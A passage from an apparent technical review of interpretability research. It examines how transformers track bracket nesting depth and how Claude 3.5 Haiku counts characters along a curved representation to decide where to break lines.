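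The bound also allows a fair comparison with recurrent networks. A recurrent network has to hold the types of all open brackets in its state, so its memory must grow in proportion to $D \log k$. The two-layer transformer needs only about $\log k$ numbers per token, because each open bracket's vector stores its type and the network can look it up. But the transformer needs numerical precision that grows with $\log n$ and more computing time on long strings.

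### What trained networks resemble

Yao and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on strings with eight bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The training strings had up to 700 tokens, and the test strings had up to 1,400. A two-layer transformer needed 30 dimensions to predict more than 95% of closing brackets correctly on the longer strings, while an LSTM needed 50. The transformer reached this accuracy only when its positional encoding was a single number proportional to the position. With learned or sinusoidal encodings, it did well on the training lengths but failed to generalize to longer strings. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show that the networks had learned the construction.

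There was already a hint of its second step in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020). In the paper's two-layer networks, each token's second-layer attention went almost entirely to one token, in a pattern that fits a stack. On long Dyck-2 strings, a network with a start symbol reached 58.82% accuracy, while a network without one failed completely.

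In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) looked for both steps in two-layer transformers with one head per layer, trained on 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The first head attended broadly, with extra weight on the beginning token, and its values for opening and closing brackets were roughly opposite. In the second head, the direction of the query and key vectors encoded depth, and their length encoded position. This is close to Yao and colleagues' construction, although the first head's values also contained each bracket's type and position, which a depth count doesn't need.

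The second head also encoded whether the depth was odd or even. Every bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is odd exactly when the number of brackets so far is odd. A network can therefore get this information from its positional encoding without counting, and use it to rule out half of the candidates for the top of the stack. When the trained networks made a mistake at moderate depths, the second head usually attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low, which is the smallest possible error that doesn't confuse odd and even depths. A head that compares approximate depths would make this kind of mistake.

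The paper's main result is that such descriptions can fail on new kinds of strings, even when they match the network on familiar ones. Friedman and colleagues reduced the second head's queries and keys to the few directions along which they varied most, then ran the network with these simplified vectors. On strings whose pattern of openings and closings had appeared in training, four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the network's predictions. On new patterns, the full network was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. Grouping the queries and keys into clusters had the same problem. Both methods captured the odd-even distinction better than the finer differences between depths, which the network needs to generalize.

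On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the full network was right about 75% of the time. Another simplified version, which gives all of the second head's attention to its highest-scoring token, did slightly better on these strings. So in some of the full network's errors, the right bracket had the highest score, but the average included too much information from other tokens.

### Cancelling pairs instead of finding one bracket

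Attention to the top of the stack is only one way to use depth. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied two-layer transformers whose first layer supplies each bracket's type and depth, and asked what the second layer must do. Their answer is a balance condition. If a bracket gets the attention score $s$ and has the value vector $v$, it contributes $e^{s}v$ to the head's output before the division by the total weight. For every matched pair, the two contributions must cancel:

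$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\, v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\, v_{\text{close}} = 0 .$$

The equation leaves out any part of the vectors that normalization removes. The condition is necessary because, if a matched pair's contributions don't cancel, they grow with every copy of the pair inserted into a string until they outweigh the bracket that is still open, even though the correct prediction stays the same.

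Attention spread evenly across the tokens can satisfy this condition. Suppose each closing bracket's value vector is the negative of its partner's. After "({}", the curly brackets cancel and only the round bracket's vector remains, divided by the string's length. Normalization removes that division, and the feed-forward part identifies the bracket's type. If several brackets are open, their vectors also encode their depths, so the feed-forward part can pick the innermost one. This works like the inventory method for counting letters, with a separate entry for each combination of type and depth. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with even attention, a causal mask, a start token and no positional encodings can solve the task for strings of any length. When they trained networks with attention fixed to be even, accuracy exceeded 99%.

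Networks trained without constraints on their attention learned different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from 40 random starting points on strings with two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and fewer than 28 tokens. All predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most did not attend to the top of the stack. On a test string of 16 brackets, the average squared difference between two networks' second-layer attention patterns was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns.

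These networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 tokens. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for changes in the network's predictions on a string when a balanced group of brackets was placed in front of it, since such a group should make no difference. Networks trained with the penalty satisfied the balance condition better and generalized better to long strings. Many of the varied attention patterns may therefore have belonged to solutions that worked only on short strings.

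Wen and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that a transformer must attend to the matching bracket, but not against depth counting. Their theory assumes that the first layer provides the depth, and even the network that cancels pairs needs the depth to tell the innermost bracket from the others.

### Does the network use the depth that a probe can read?

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* directly tests transformers' use of nesting depth. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, and on harder variants with up to 40 types and a depth of up to 18. The main models were between 98.2% and 100% accurate on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

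They looked for the depth, the top of the stack, and the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The table shows how well the probe recovered depth and distance in one of the main models, measured by the correlation between its estimates and the true values. The network had already seen the longer and deeper strings, but the probe had not.

| Quantity | Familiar strings | Longer strings | Deeper strings |
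|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Distance | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

So the probe could read depth only moderately well from this model, though in the harder variants it explained between 71% and 89% of the variance in depth. The second layer's head put at least 98% of its attention on the top of the stack, so no probe was needed to find it.

When the researchers removed the depth directions from the vectors, accuracy in the harder variants didn't fall. Removing the two main distance directions from a main model also had no effect, whereas removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. But when they stopped the second head from attending to the top of the stack, accuracy in the harder variants fell by about 97 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random token. They conclude that the network relies on the top of the stack, not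 on depth or distance.

This conclusion is well supported for the network's last step but not for the step before it. The probes read the output of the final layer, after the second head has already found its bracket. In the construction of Yao and colleagues, the head has already used depth by that point, and the network could discard it without harm. The ablation would give the same result whether or not the head had used depth to find the top of the stack.

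In a more direct test, described in the paper's appendix, the researchers removed the probe's directions from the second head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends. The head's attention to the top of the stack dropped by 0.78 when they removed eight dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. They take this as a sign that the head uses the information. However, they don't say whether these directions came from the depth probe or the distance probe. They also report no comparison with random directions, which matters because removing any 32 of the model's 64 dimensions could do considerable damage.

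The patching experiment in the same paper can't settle the matter either. It changes the type of an opening bracket and then restores the original activations at the closing bracket. Restoring them before the second head has no effect, while restoring them after it fully repairs the prediction. This shows that the bracket's type arrives through the second head. But changing the type leaves every depth unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test how the head selects which position to attend to.

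### Depth counting and its rivals

The best evidence that trained networks count depth is still indirect. The networks of Friedman and colleagues average opposite values for opening and closing brackets, arrange their queries and keys by depth, and confuse neighbouring depths of the same parity. They are unlikely to be cancelling brackets from the inside out instead, since that method needs about one layer per level of nesting and the networks had two layers for ten or more levels.

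At least one network seems to have worked differently. When the main model in the 2026 study was retrained from other random starting points, one run reached similar accuracy with a specialized head in the first layer instead of the second. No earlier attention layer has computed the brackets' depths at that point, so a first-layer head can compare only their types and positions. If that head finds the top of the stack, it can't be doing so by matching depths. The paper doesn't establish what the head does.

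A decisive test would be to change the depth stored in a token's vector. Suppose a round bracket is open at depth 1 and a curly bracket at depth 2. Before the second layer, researchers would replace the depth in the current token's vector with a depth of 1 from another string, leaving the token's position and type unchanged. If the network finds brackets by depth, its attention should shift to the round bracket, and it should predict a round closing bracket instead of a curly one. None of these studies reports such a test.

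## How does a language model represent the number of characters in a line?

The bracket networks were small and trained only on brackets, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to count characters as a by-product of predicting ordinary text, some of which has a fixed line width. To study this count, Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed its line breaks and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. The model adapted to every width, and by the third line of a text it predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

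The character count at a token includes the token's own characters. For example, in the line that ends "also called" and should break before "aluminum", the count at "called" is 42.

### Ten overlapping features

Two sparse features were active on the word "called" and seemed to respond to position in the line. One responded to character counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to counts of about 45 to 65. To find more, Gurnee and colleagues searched a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten whose average activity varied strongly and smoothly with the character count.

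The ranges of these features overlap, so two of them are active for most counts. If both features on "called" are active, the count is probably between 45 and 55 or just outside that range, and their relative strength narrows it down further. The ranges also widen as the count grows, so the features distinguish small counts more precisely than large ones.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. They also note that brains typically represent larger numbers more coarsely. These parallels concern only how the features and neurons respond and don't show that brains and transformers count in the same way.

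### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the ten features were parts of a continuous structure. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with that count. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages form a curve, called the count manifold, that looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three. The ten features alone reproduce this curve closely, apart from slight kinks near each feature's direction.

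The 95% figure applies only to the averages. Individual tokens' vectors also contain information about the word, the topic and much else. Averaging can also make a representation look smoother than it is. If every token's vector sat at one of ten fixed points, and the mix of points changed gradually with the count, the averages would still trace a connected path. The overlapping features are some evidence against such fixed points, because the vector for the single token "called" lay between two of those features.

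Gurnee and colleagues propose that the point on the curve nearest to a token's vector gives the model's estimate of the count, and that the vector's length within the six-dimensional subspace indicates how certain that estimate is.

### How a linear probe can read a curve

The linear probe that explains 98.5% of the variance in Claude's character count (an $R^2$ of 0.985) reads the residual stream after layer 1. The helix described earlier has one straight component for such a probe to read, but a curve with no straight component can reach the same score. Suppose the counts are evenly spaced around half a circle. Let $x$ run from −1 at the lowest count to 1 at the highest, and let the vector for each count be $(\sin\frac{\pi x}{2}, \cos\frac{\pi x}{2})$. A linear probe that reads only the first coordinate reaches

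$$R^2 = \frac{\left(\int_{-1}^{1} x \sin\frac{\pi x}{2}\,dx\right)^2}{\int_{-1}^{1} x^2\,dx \,\int_{-1}^{1} \sin^2\frac{\pi x}{2}\,dx} = \frac{(8/\pi^2)^2}{2/3} \approx 0.986 .$$

The close match with Claude is a coincidence, because Claude's curve is not a half circle. But the calculation shows that a linear probe can fit a path almost perfectly even when the path turns through 180 degrees.

More complicated curves can also be easy to read with a linear probe. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves this for vectors whose components are sine and cosine waves of a quantity such as a date. The probe can combine the waves to approximate a straight line. For a one-dimensional quantity, the unexplained share of the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of components the probe uses.

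An $R^2$ of 0.985 still leaves a typical error of about 5 characters. Counts spread evenly from 1 to 150 have a standard deviation of about 43, so if 1.5% of the variance is unexplained, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.015} \times 43 \approx 5$. Gurnee and colleagues also used a different kind of probe, with 150 classifiers, one for each count, and it had a root mean squared error of 5 after layer 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the estimates are wrong by more than 5 characters.

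An error of 5 characters is slightly more than the length of an average token, about 4.5 characters. An estimate with that error is too imprecise for the "aluminum" example, where the word exceeds the limit by one character. Gurnee and colleagues take the error as a sign of noise in the representation itself, which would fit the wide ranges of the features. A better probe might recover the count more accurately, so 5 characters is an upper limit on the imprecision at that layer. The model also refines its estimate later, as the vectors for neighbouring counts become easier to tell apart between layers 0 and 3.

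### Changing the stored count

The model might not use the curve, even though the curve can be read from it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the curve at a single early layer by setting the leading principal components of the average vectors to zero. They compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. Removing the count directions made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.

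Directions in the residual stream can carry several kinds of information at once, so removing them may destroy more than the count. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less likely here, because the count is present at nearly every token and would interfere with anything that shared its directions. The result supports their view, since losing other important information should have harmed other predictions too.

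In a second experiment, they replaced the count in the "aluminum" prompt with another one. If $a$ is the original activation and $\mu_c$ is the average activation for count $c$, the new activation is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

The intervention replaces the part of the vector that corresponds to the character count and leaves the rest unchanged. The substitution was made at three neighbouring early layers on the last two tokens, "also" and "called", with the count for "also" set six lower than the count for "called" to keep the two consistent. With a limit of 50 characters, "aluminum" fits after a count of 41 or less, so a low substituted count should lead the model to write the word and a high one should lead it to break the line. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vector that corresponds to the count was enough to change the model's decision.

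This is stronger evidence than the ablation, but it covers only one prompt. It shows that the six-dimensional subspace matters, but not that the exact shape of the curve does. A straight line through the same subspace might pass a similar test if the later layers were built to use it.

### Why distant counts become similar again

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite directions. In Claude, the vectors on the curve for neighbouring character counts point in similar directions. As the counts get further apart, the similarity falls below zero and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and found it in the average activations, the probes and the features.

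Ringing arises when a model has to fit many distinguishable vectors into few dimensions. Suppose 150 counts are arranged in a circle, and the vector for each count should be similar to those of its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. Real counts have a first and a last value, but a circle simplifies the mathematics. These conditions can be met in 150 dimensions but not in five, so the problem is to find the five-dimensional arrangement that comes closest.

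Let $x$ be the angle between two counts on the circle. The desired similarity $f(x)$ is a narrow peak around $x = 0$, and like any symmetric pattern on a circle it is a sum of cosine waves, known as its Fourier series:

$$f(x) = a_0 + 2a_1 \cos x + 2a_2 \cos 2x + 2a_3 \cos 3x + \dots$$

The constant takes up one dimension. Each wave takes up two, one for a cosine and one for a sine, because $\cos k(\theta - \varphi) = \cos k\theta \cos k\varphi + \sin k\theta \sin k\varphi$. With five dimensions, there is room for the constant and the first two waves. For a very narrow peak the first few coefficients are nearly equal. Setting them equal, and scaling the result so that every count has a similarity of 1 with itself, gives

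$$s(x) = \frac{1 + 2\cos x + 2\cos 2x}{5} .$$

| Angle between two counts | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the full series, the waves cancel each other everywhere except near zero. Without the faster waves, the cancellation is incomplete and leaves a ripple, so two counts on opposite sides of the circle are more similar than two counts 108 degrees apart. The term "ringing" comes from engineering, where removing the high frequencies from a sharp pulse produces the same ripple.

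Ringing is stronger when the desired peak is narrower. For a broader peak, the coefficients fall off faster. If each is half the one before, the similarity becomes $(1 + \cos x + 0.5\cos 2x)/2.5$. It falls to 0.1 at 120 degrees and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees, so it still rebounds but never drops below zero. In Claude's representation, the secondary peaks grow as the main peaks narrow between layers 0 and 3, as expected.

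The rebound in similarity indicates a curve that bends back towards itself, because similarity along a straight line never rises again as the counts get further apart. Negative similarity alone would be little evidence of a curve. If researchers first subtract the average of all the vectors, as PCA does, some similarities have to be negative whatever the shape. On a straight line, counts on the same side of the average would then have a similarity of 1 with each other and −1 with those on the other side.

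### A simulation with attraction and repulsion

Gurnee and colleagues also produced ringing without Fourier series. They simulated 100 points, again arranged as a circle, and confined them to the surface of a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled all the others. That range roughly matches the probes' error of 5 characters, within which the model can't reliably distinguish counts. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them showed two rings.

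Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more and increased the ringing. In three dimensions, the points formed a curve like the seam of a baseball.

The printed formula for the forces doesn't quite match this description. In the formula, the attraction falls to zero for points three steps apart and becomes repulsion for points four to six steps apart. This may be a misprint, but anyone repeating the simulation from the formula would use a narrower zone of attraction than the text describes.

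Both models produce ringing, but with the Fourier curve a single linear map can move every count one step further along, which generally isn't possible with the curves from the simulation. It is possible with Claude's curve, at least approximately, and the attention heads that compare the count with the line width depend on this property.

### What "optimal" means here

Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as optimal. In the Fourier model, this means that the leading Fourier components match a specified set of similarities between every pair of counts as closely as a fixed number of dimensions allows, measured by the total squared error in the similarities. The optimum is therefore only as relevant as the specified similarities. The simulation also relies on an assumption about which points attract and which repel each other.

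Neither model shows that training a language model on text leads to these similarities. Training plausibly favours vectors that separate distant counts, since confusing 20 with 60 would put line breaks in the wrong places, but Gurnee and colleagues don't derive this from the training objective. The ideal curve also treats all counts alike, whereas Claude's features widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier components explained up to 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which by construction explain as much as possible.

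Karkada and colleagues come closer to an explanation based on training, although for other quantities. They study word embeddings, which are vectors that a simple model learns from how often pairs of words occur near each other. This frequency often depends mainly on the distance between the two words on some scale. For example, how often two months appear together depends mostly on the time between them. Karkada and colleagues prove that under this condition the learned vectors consist of sine and cosine waves.

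The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, so months form a loop and years form an open curve. The faster waves add ripples to both. The predicted shapes closely matched both the embeddings that Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models. Here the similarities come from the text, so they don't have to be assumed.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to character counts. A model can observe which words appear near "March", but a count of 42 characters never appears in the text. The model has to compute it, and many different words can appear at that position. The theory also requires a difference of ten characters to be equivalent everywhere on the scale, which the widening features contradict. An explanation for character counts would have to start from what the model needs to predict at each position, and no one has yet worked this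 out.

### Earlier curves in GPT-2

Researchers had already found similar curves in simpler settings. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 token positions, which it adds to the token's own vector at the input. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) reports that in the smallest version of GPT-2, these position vectors form a helix in three dimensions chosen by PCA, which hold 90% of the vectors' variance across all 768 dimensions. Yedidia points out that a human engineer might have put the vectors on a straight line instead.

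Yedidia saw a clear helix in eight of nine GPT-2 models, five of which came from Stanford rather than OpenAI. The exception was the largest, GPT-2 XL. He credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing earlier that the similarity between position vectors rises and falls periodically, as expected from a helix. In OpenAI's models, the first positions were also spaced further apart than later ones, much like the small counts in Claude.

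GPT-2 is given each token's position as an input, while Claude has to work out the character count. GPT-2's helix therefore shows that training can produce a curve even when each position's vector could be anywhere, including on a straight line. Yedidia left open why training produces a curve.

### Which distances on a curve are meaningful

Ringing makes it hard to interpret the distance between two vectors, because counts that are far apart can still have similar vectors. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a solution in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a set of possible values together with a distance between them. If the feature is the year, for example, the values might be the numbers 1900 to 1999, and the distance might be the difference between two years. Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction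 in the model's activations, and that this direction changes continuously with the value. If the values form an interval, the directions form an unbroken curve that never crosses itself.

Their second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance $d$ between them and falls as it grows. They write the similarity as $g(d^2)$, where $g$ is some smooth function with $g(0) = 1$ and a negative slope at zero. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance between them is

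$$\lVert v - v' \rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\, d^2 .$$

A small step between values therefore becomes a step $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long on the curve. These steps add up, so distance along the curve is proportional to distance between the values. In the five-dimensional circle above, the similarity is about $1 - x^2$ for small angles in radians, so the factor is $\sqrt{2}$. This argument doesn't depend on how similar distant values are, so ringing doesn't affect it.

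Modell and colleagues tested this on years in GPT-2, and on colours and dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but the distances between them didn't fit a scale with evenly spaced years. Modell and colleagues got a much better fit, with a correlation of 0.99, by placing each year according to the logarithm of its distance from 2019. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose this scale after the evenly spaced one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance. For dates, the ordinary calendar distance gave a correlation of 0.97 without any adjustment.

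The same method would suit character counts. The features widen as the count grows, which suggests that 20 and 21 are farther apart along the curve than 120 and 121. Measuring these distances would show how quickly the model's resolution declines. Gurnee and colleagues report the widening but don't fit such a scale to it.

Modell and colleagues suggest that these curves bend because bending lets later layers compute more with linear operations. If a value $z$ lies on a straight line, a linear readout can only scale and shift it, but a curve through more dimensions can also let the readout recover $z^2$ or other functions of $z$.

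### Are the ten features natural units?

The ten features could reflect either the model or the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder has a fixed number of entries to cover everything a model represents, and a larger one might cut the same curve into more pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a plain circle. As the dictionary grew from 4 to 8 to 24 entries, each entry covered a shorter arc and the training loss kept falling slightly. The number of features on such a circle depends on the size of the dictionary and is not a property of the circle.

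This could also prevent a dictionary from finding other features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a curve falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of dictionary entries used for it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the loss on a common curve falls so slowly that adding entries there reduces the total loss more than adding entries for rare features. In one simulation with a single curve of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other entries went to the curve.

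Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When their artificial points varied in distance from the origin as well as in direction, the loss stopped improving after about two entries per dimension. Varying the distance may be more realistic, since a feature can be present more or less strongly. They are also unsure how ripples would change the outcome.

Gurnee and colleagues checked this for Claude by comparing dictionaries of three sizes. All three had features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening, so the researchers conclude that the division is "in some sense canonical". They suspect that the start of the line serves as an anchor. This would explain the difference from the plain circle, where rotating any division gives an equally good one.

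The ten features in Claude probably bear only a superficial resemblance to the twelve or so that two entries per dimension would give for a six-dimensional curve. In the experiments of Michaud and colleagues, the two entries pointed in opposite directions along each axis, so about half of all the entries would be active for a typical point. In Claude, only two or three features are active at a time, each for its own stretch of the curve.

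The comparison of dictionaries is good evidence that larger ones don't keep dividing the curve into shorter pieces, but it covers only three sizes, so much larger dictionaries might still do so. Gurnee and colleagues also selected features with smooth response curves, which could have excluded small or irregular pieces. They did find some splitting of another kind, in which three features respond to roughly the same counts, from about 20 to 45 characters. One is active at all line widths, another mainly on wide lines and the third mainly when the line is nearly full.

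## How is the character count computed and used to break the line?

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the length of each token in its embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters. In the first two principal components the averages lie roughly on a circle, and in the third they oscillate, much like a smaller version of the curve for character counts. These three components capture 70% of the variance. The model also has overlapping sparse features for short, medium and long tokens. Some very common tokens activate none of these features, perhaps because a feature specific to such a token already implies its length.

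To get the character count, the model has to add up these lengths from the last line break onwards, which it does mostly with attention. The outputs of attention heads affect the stored count about four times as much as those of the feed-forward parts, so Gurnee and colleagues leave the feed-forward parts out of their explanation.

### A toy head and its range

Their simplest model of the process has one head, which counts by moving its attention away from the last line break. At the start of a line, the line break gets all of the attention. Each later token then takes a fixed share $\alpha$, so that after $j$ tokens the line break has $1 - \alpha j$ left. The line break adds nothing to the output. Every other token adds a vector in the same direction $d$, with a length equal to its number of characters $\ell_i$. The output is therefore

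$$\sum_{i=1}^{j} \alpha\, \ell_i\, d = \alpha\, c\, d ,$$

where $c$ is the character count. The line break works as a fixed reference here, just as a beginning token does for a count over the whole text.

As an example, we assume that the line "element with atomic number 13, also called" has room to continue with "aluminum, which is". We also assume that each word and the space before it form one token, and that each comma is a separate token. The table shows some of the values for $\alpha = 0.1$.

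| Latest token | element | number | called | aluminum | , | which | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens since the line break | 1 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Character count | 7 | 26 | 42 | 51 | 52 | 58 | 61 |
| Attention on the line break | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of the output | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The output is exactly a tenth of the count through the tenth token. By then the line break receives no attention, and the weights must still sum to one. If the head then attends evenly to the ten most recent tokens, it has to drop "element" when it reaches "which", so its output falls from 5.2 to 5.1 even though the count rises from 52 to 58.

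The head's range is $1/\alpha$ tokens. A line of 150 characters has about 33 tokens, so a single head could cover it only with an $\alpha$ of 0.03 or less. Each extra character would then lengthen the output by 0.03 instead of 0.1. The output is an average of the token vectors, so it can't be longer than the longest of them. A head that covers more tokens therefore has to divide the same range of output lengths into smaller steps, which makes neighbouring counts harder to tell apart.

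The toy head also needs information about position. If the scores were fixed, the line break's attention share would fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly, as the beginning token's does. For the share to decline steadily, the line break's score must exceed every other token's by $\ln(1/\alpha - j)$ after $j$ tokens. In the example, this margin shrinks from about 2.2 after one token to about 0.7 after eight.

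### The counting heads in Claude

The counting heads that Gurnee and colleagues found in layer 0, the model's first layer, are cruder than the toy head. Each one attends only to the last line break for the first $s$ tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over up to $r$ of the most recent tokens. The values of $s$ and $r$ differ from head to head.

While such a head attends only to the line break, the line must still be short, and the head writes an estimate of about $4s$ characters, since a typical token has about 4. Once the head no longer attends to the line break, the line must have at least $s + r$ tokens, and the estimate is about $4(s + r)$. In between, the head writes a mixture of the two estimates. It also adjusts its estimate depending on whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

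One of these heads attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, and then to the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the line break, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters and counteracts those of 30 to 80. When it doesn't attend to the line break, its output favours a count of about 40, the length of eight five-character tokens. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, the output shifts towards counts of 10 to 35 and away from counts above 40. Tokens with five or more characters shift it in the opposite direction.

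In the toy example, the eight tokens up to "called" average 5.25 characters. A head of this kind would start from about 40 and adjust upwards, bringing it close to the true count of 42. But after 24 tokens of similar length, its output would be much the same, because the line break no longer affects it. Gurnee and colleagues compare each head to a classifier that distinguishes the beginning of a line from what comes later, with a rough correction for token length.

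Most of these heads also attend more strongly to longer tokens. This could be another way of accounting for length, besides the adjustment in the output.

### From straight lines to a curve

The outputs of each counting head in layer 0 lie nearly on a straight line, but the sum across heads follows a curve because the heads' outputs change at different places in the line of text. For example, if head A's output changes only during the first 20 characters, and head B's changes only during the next 20 and in a perpendicular direction, the sum moves in A's direction first and then turns to move in B's.

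| Character count | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of head A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output of head B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The sum first moves along A's direction and then along B's, so it makes a right-angled turn at 20 characters. If the two ranges overlap, the turn becomes gradual, and with more heads the path can turn several times. Using several heads also solves the problem of range, because each head has to cover only part of the line.

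In layer 1, the heads make a similar calculation, but they can also use the estimates from layer 0. The layer 1 heads' outputs are already curved because the vectors they average lie on a curve. Together, these heads make the estimate more precise.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the heads' accuracy by summing their outputs, comparing the sum with the probe for each possible count, and taking the best match as the estimate. The five main heads in layer 0 reached an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, these figures would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters. The linear probe on the whole residual stream after layer 1 reached a higher $R^2$ of 0.985. Other heads and the feed-forward parts may account for the difference, but a probe fitted directly to the count also has an advantage over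 choosing the best match.

The character count is therefore a recomputed count, with only one step of reuse, in layer 1. A head there reads the estimates stored at the tokens it attends to, so earlier counts influence later ones.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of a line at the line break that ends it. Line breaks have their own family of sparse features, which respond to the number of characters since the previous line break. The model seems to compute this number in much the same way as the character count, though with a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the heads differ because, when the current token is itself a line break, a head has to use the previous line break as its reference, which requires some change to the usual attention pattern.

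Boundary heads compare the current character count with the line width. The first evidence for them came from the sparse features in the "aluminum" prompt, where one head linked a feature for current counts of 35 to 50 characters with a feature for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters. The query comes from the current token and depends on the character count, and the key comes from the earlier line break and depends on the line width.

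Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for every character count and every line width, then compared the two sets of vectors. In the residual stream, each count's vector is most similar to the vector for the equal line width, but the cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.25. After the boundary head's query and key weights transform the vectors, the similarity peaks close to 1, where the count is slightly smaller than the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

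They describe this as a twist that lines up count $i$ with line width $k = i + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small offset. If the offset were 5, for example, the head would attend most strongly to a line break with a width of 50 when the current line reached 45 characters, and to one with a width of 120 at 115 characters. The same weights thus detect the end of the line at any width. They also work with other separators, such as double line breaks or vertical bars, because how the head compares lengths doesn't depend on which separator it copies.

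The similarities show ringing (they rise and fall with distance), so a count far from the line width can still partly match it. Softmax reduces this effect by giving these weaker matches little weight.

### Why one boundary head is not enough

A boundary head's attention rises as the line approaches the head's preferred distance from the end, then falls. Two different distances can therefore produce the same output. For instance, one head gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain. The model resolves this ambiguity by using several heads with different offsets. The table lists the distances over which the outputs of three heads in the same layer change most.

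| Boundary head | Characters remaining |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
| Head 2 | 5–15 |

The output of head 0 changes little between 10 and 15 characters, but the outputs of the other two heads change over that range. As with the counting heads, each boundary head's output lies nearly along a line, and the sum of the outputs forms a curve. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance among the average vectors for different numbers of remaining characters, and these vectors are about evenly spaced along the curve. The model has several groups of boundary heads in different layers, usually with about three heads each.

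After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would have to be others, because a single head couldn't produce enough curvature in the output. This supports their geometric account more than a description of the first head alone would, since many descriptions could fit a head they had already examined.

They also tried both character-count interventions on the number of characters remaining. Removing the two-dimensional subspace again mainly harmed the model's ability to predict line breaks, and substituting a different number in the "aluminum" prompt changed the probability of a line break. The completion they considered, "aluminum" with a space before and a full stop after, needs room for ten characters.

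### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, sparse features respond when the end of the line is near, regardless of what comes next. In later layers, other features also depend on the next word. Break predictors are active only when the most likely next token is too long for the remaining space, and they raise the probability of a line break. Break suppressors are active when the token just fits, and they lower that probability.

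In the "aluminum" prompt, a break predictor has more influence on the output than any other feature. Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching end of the line.

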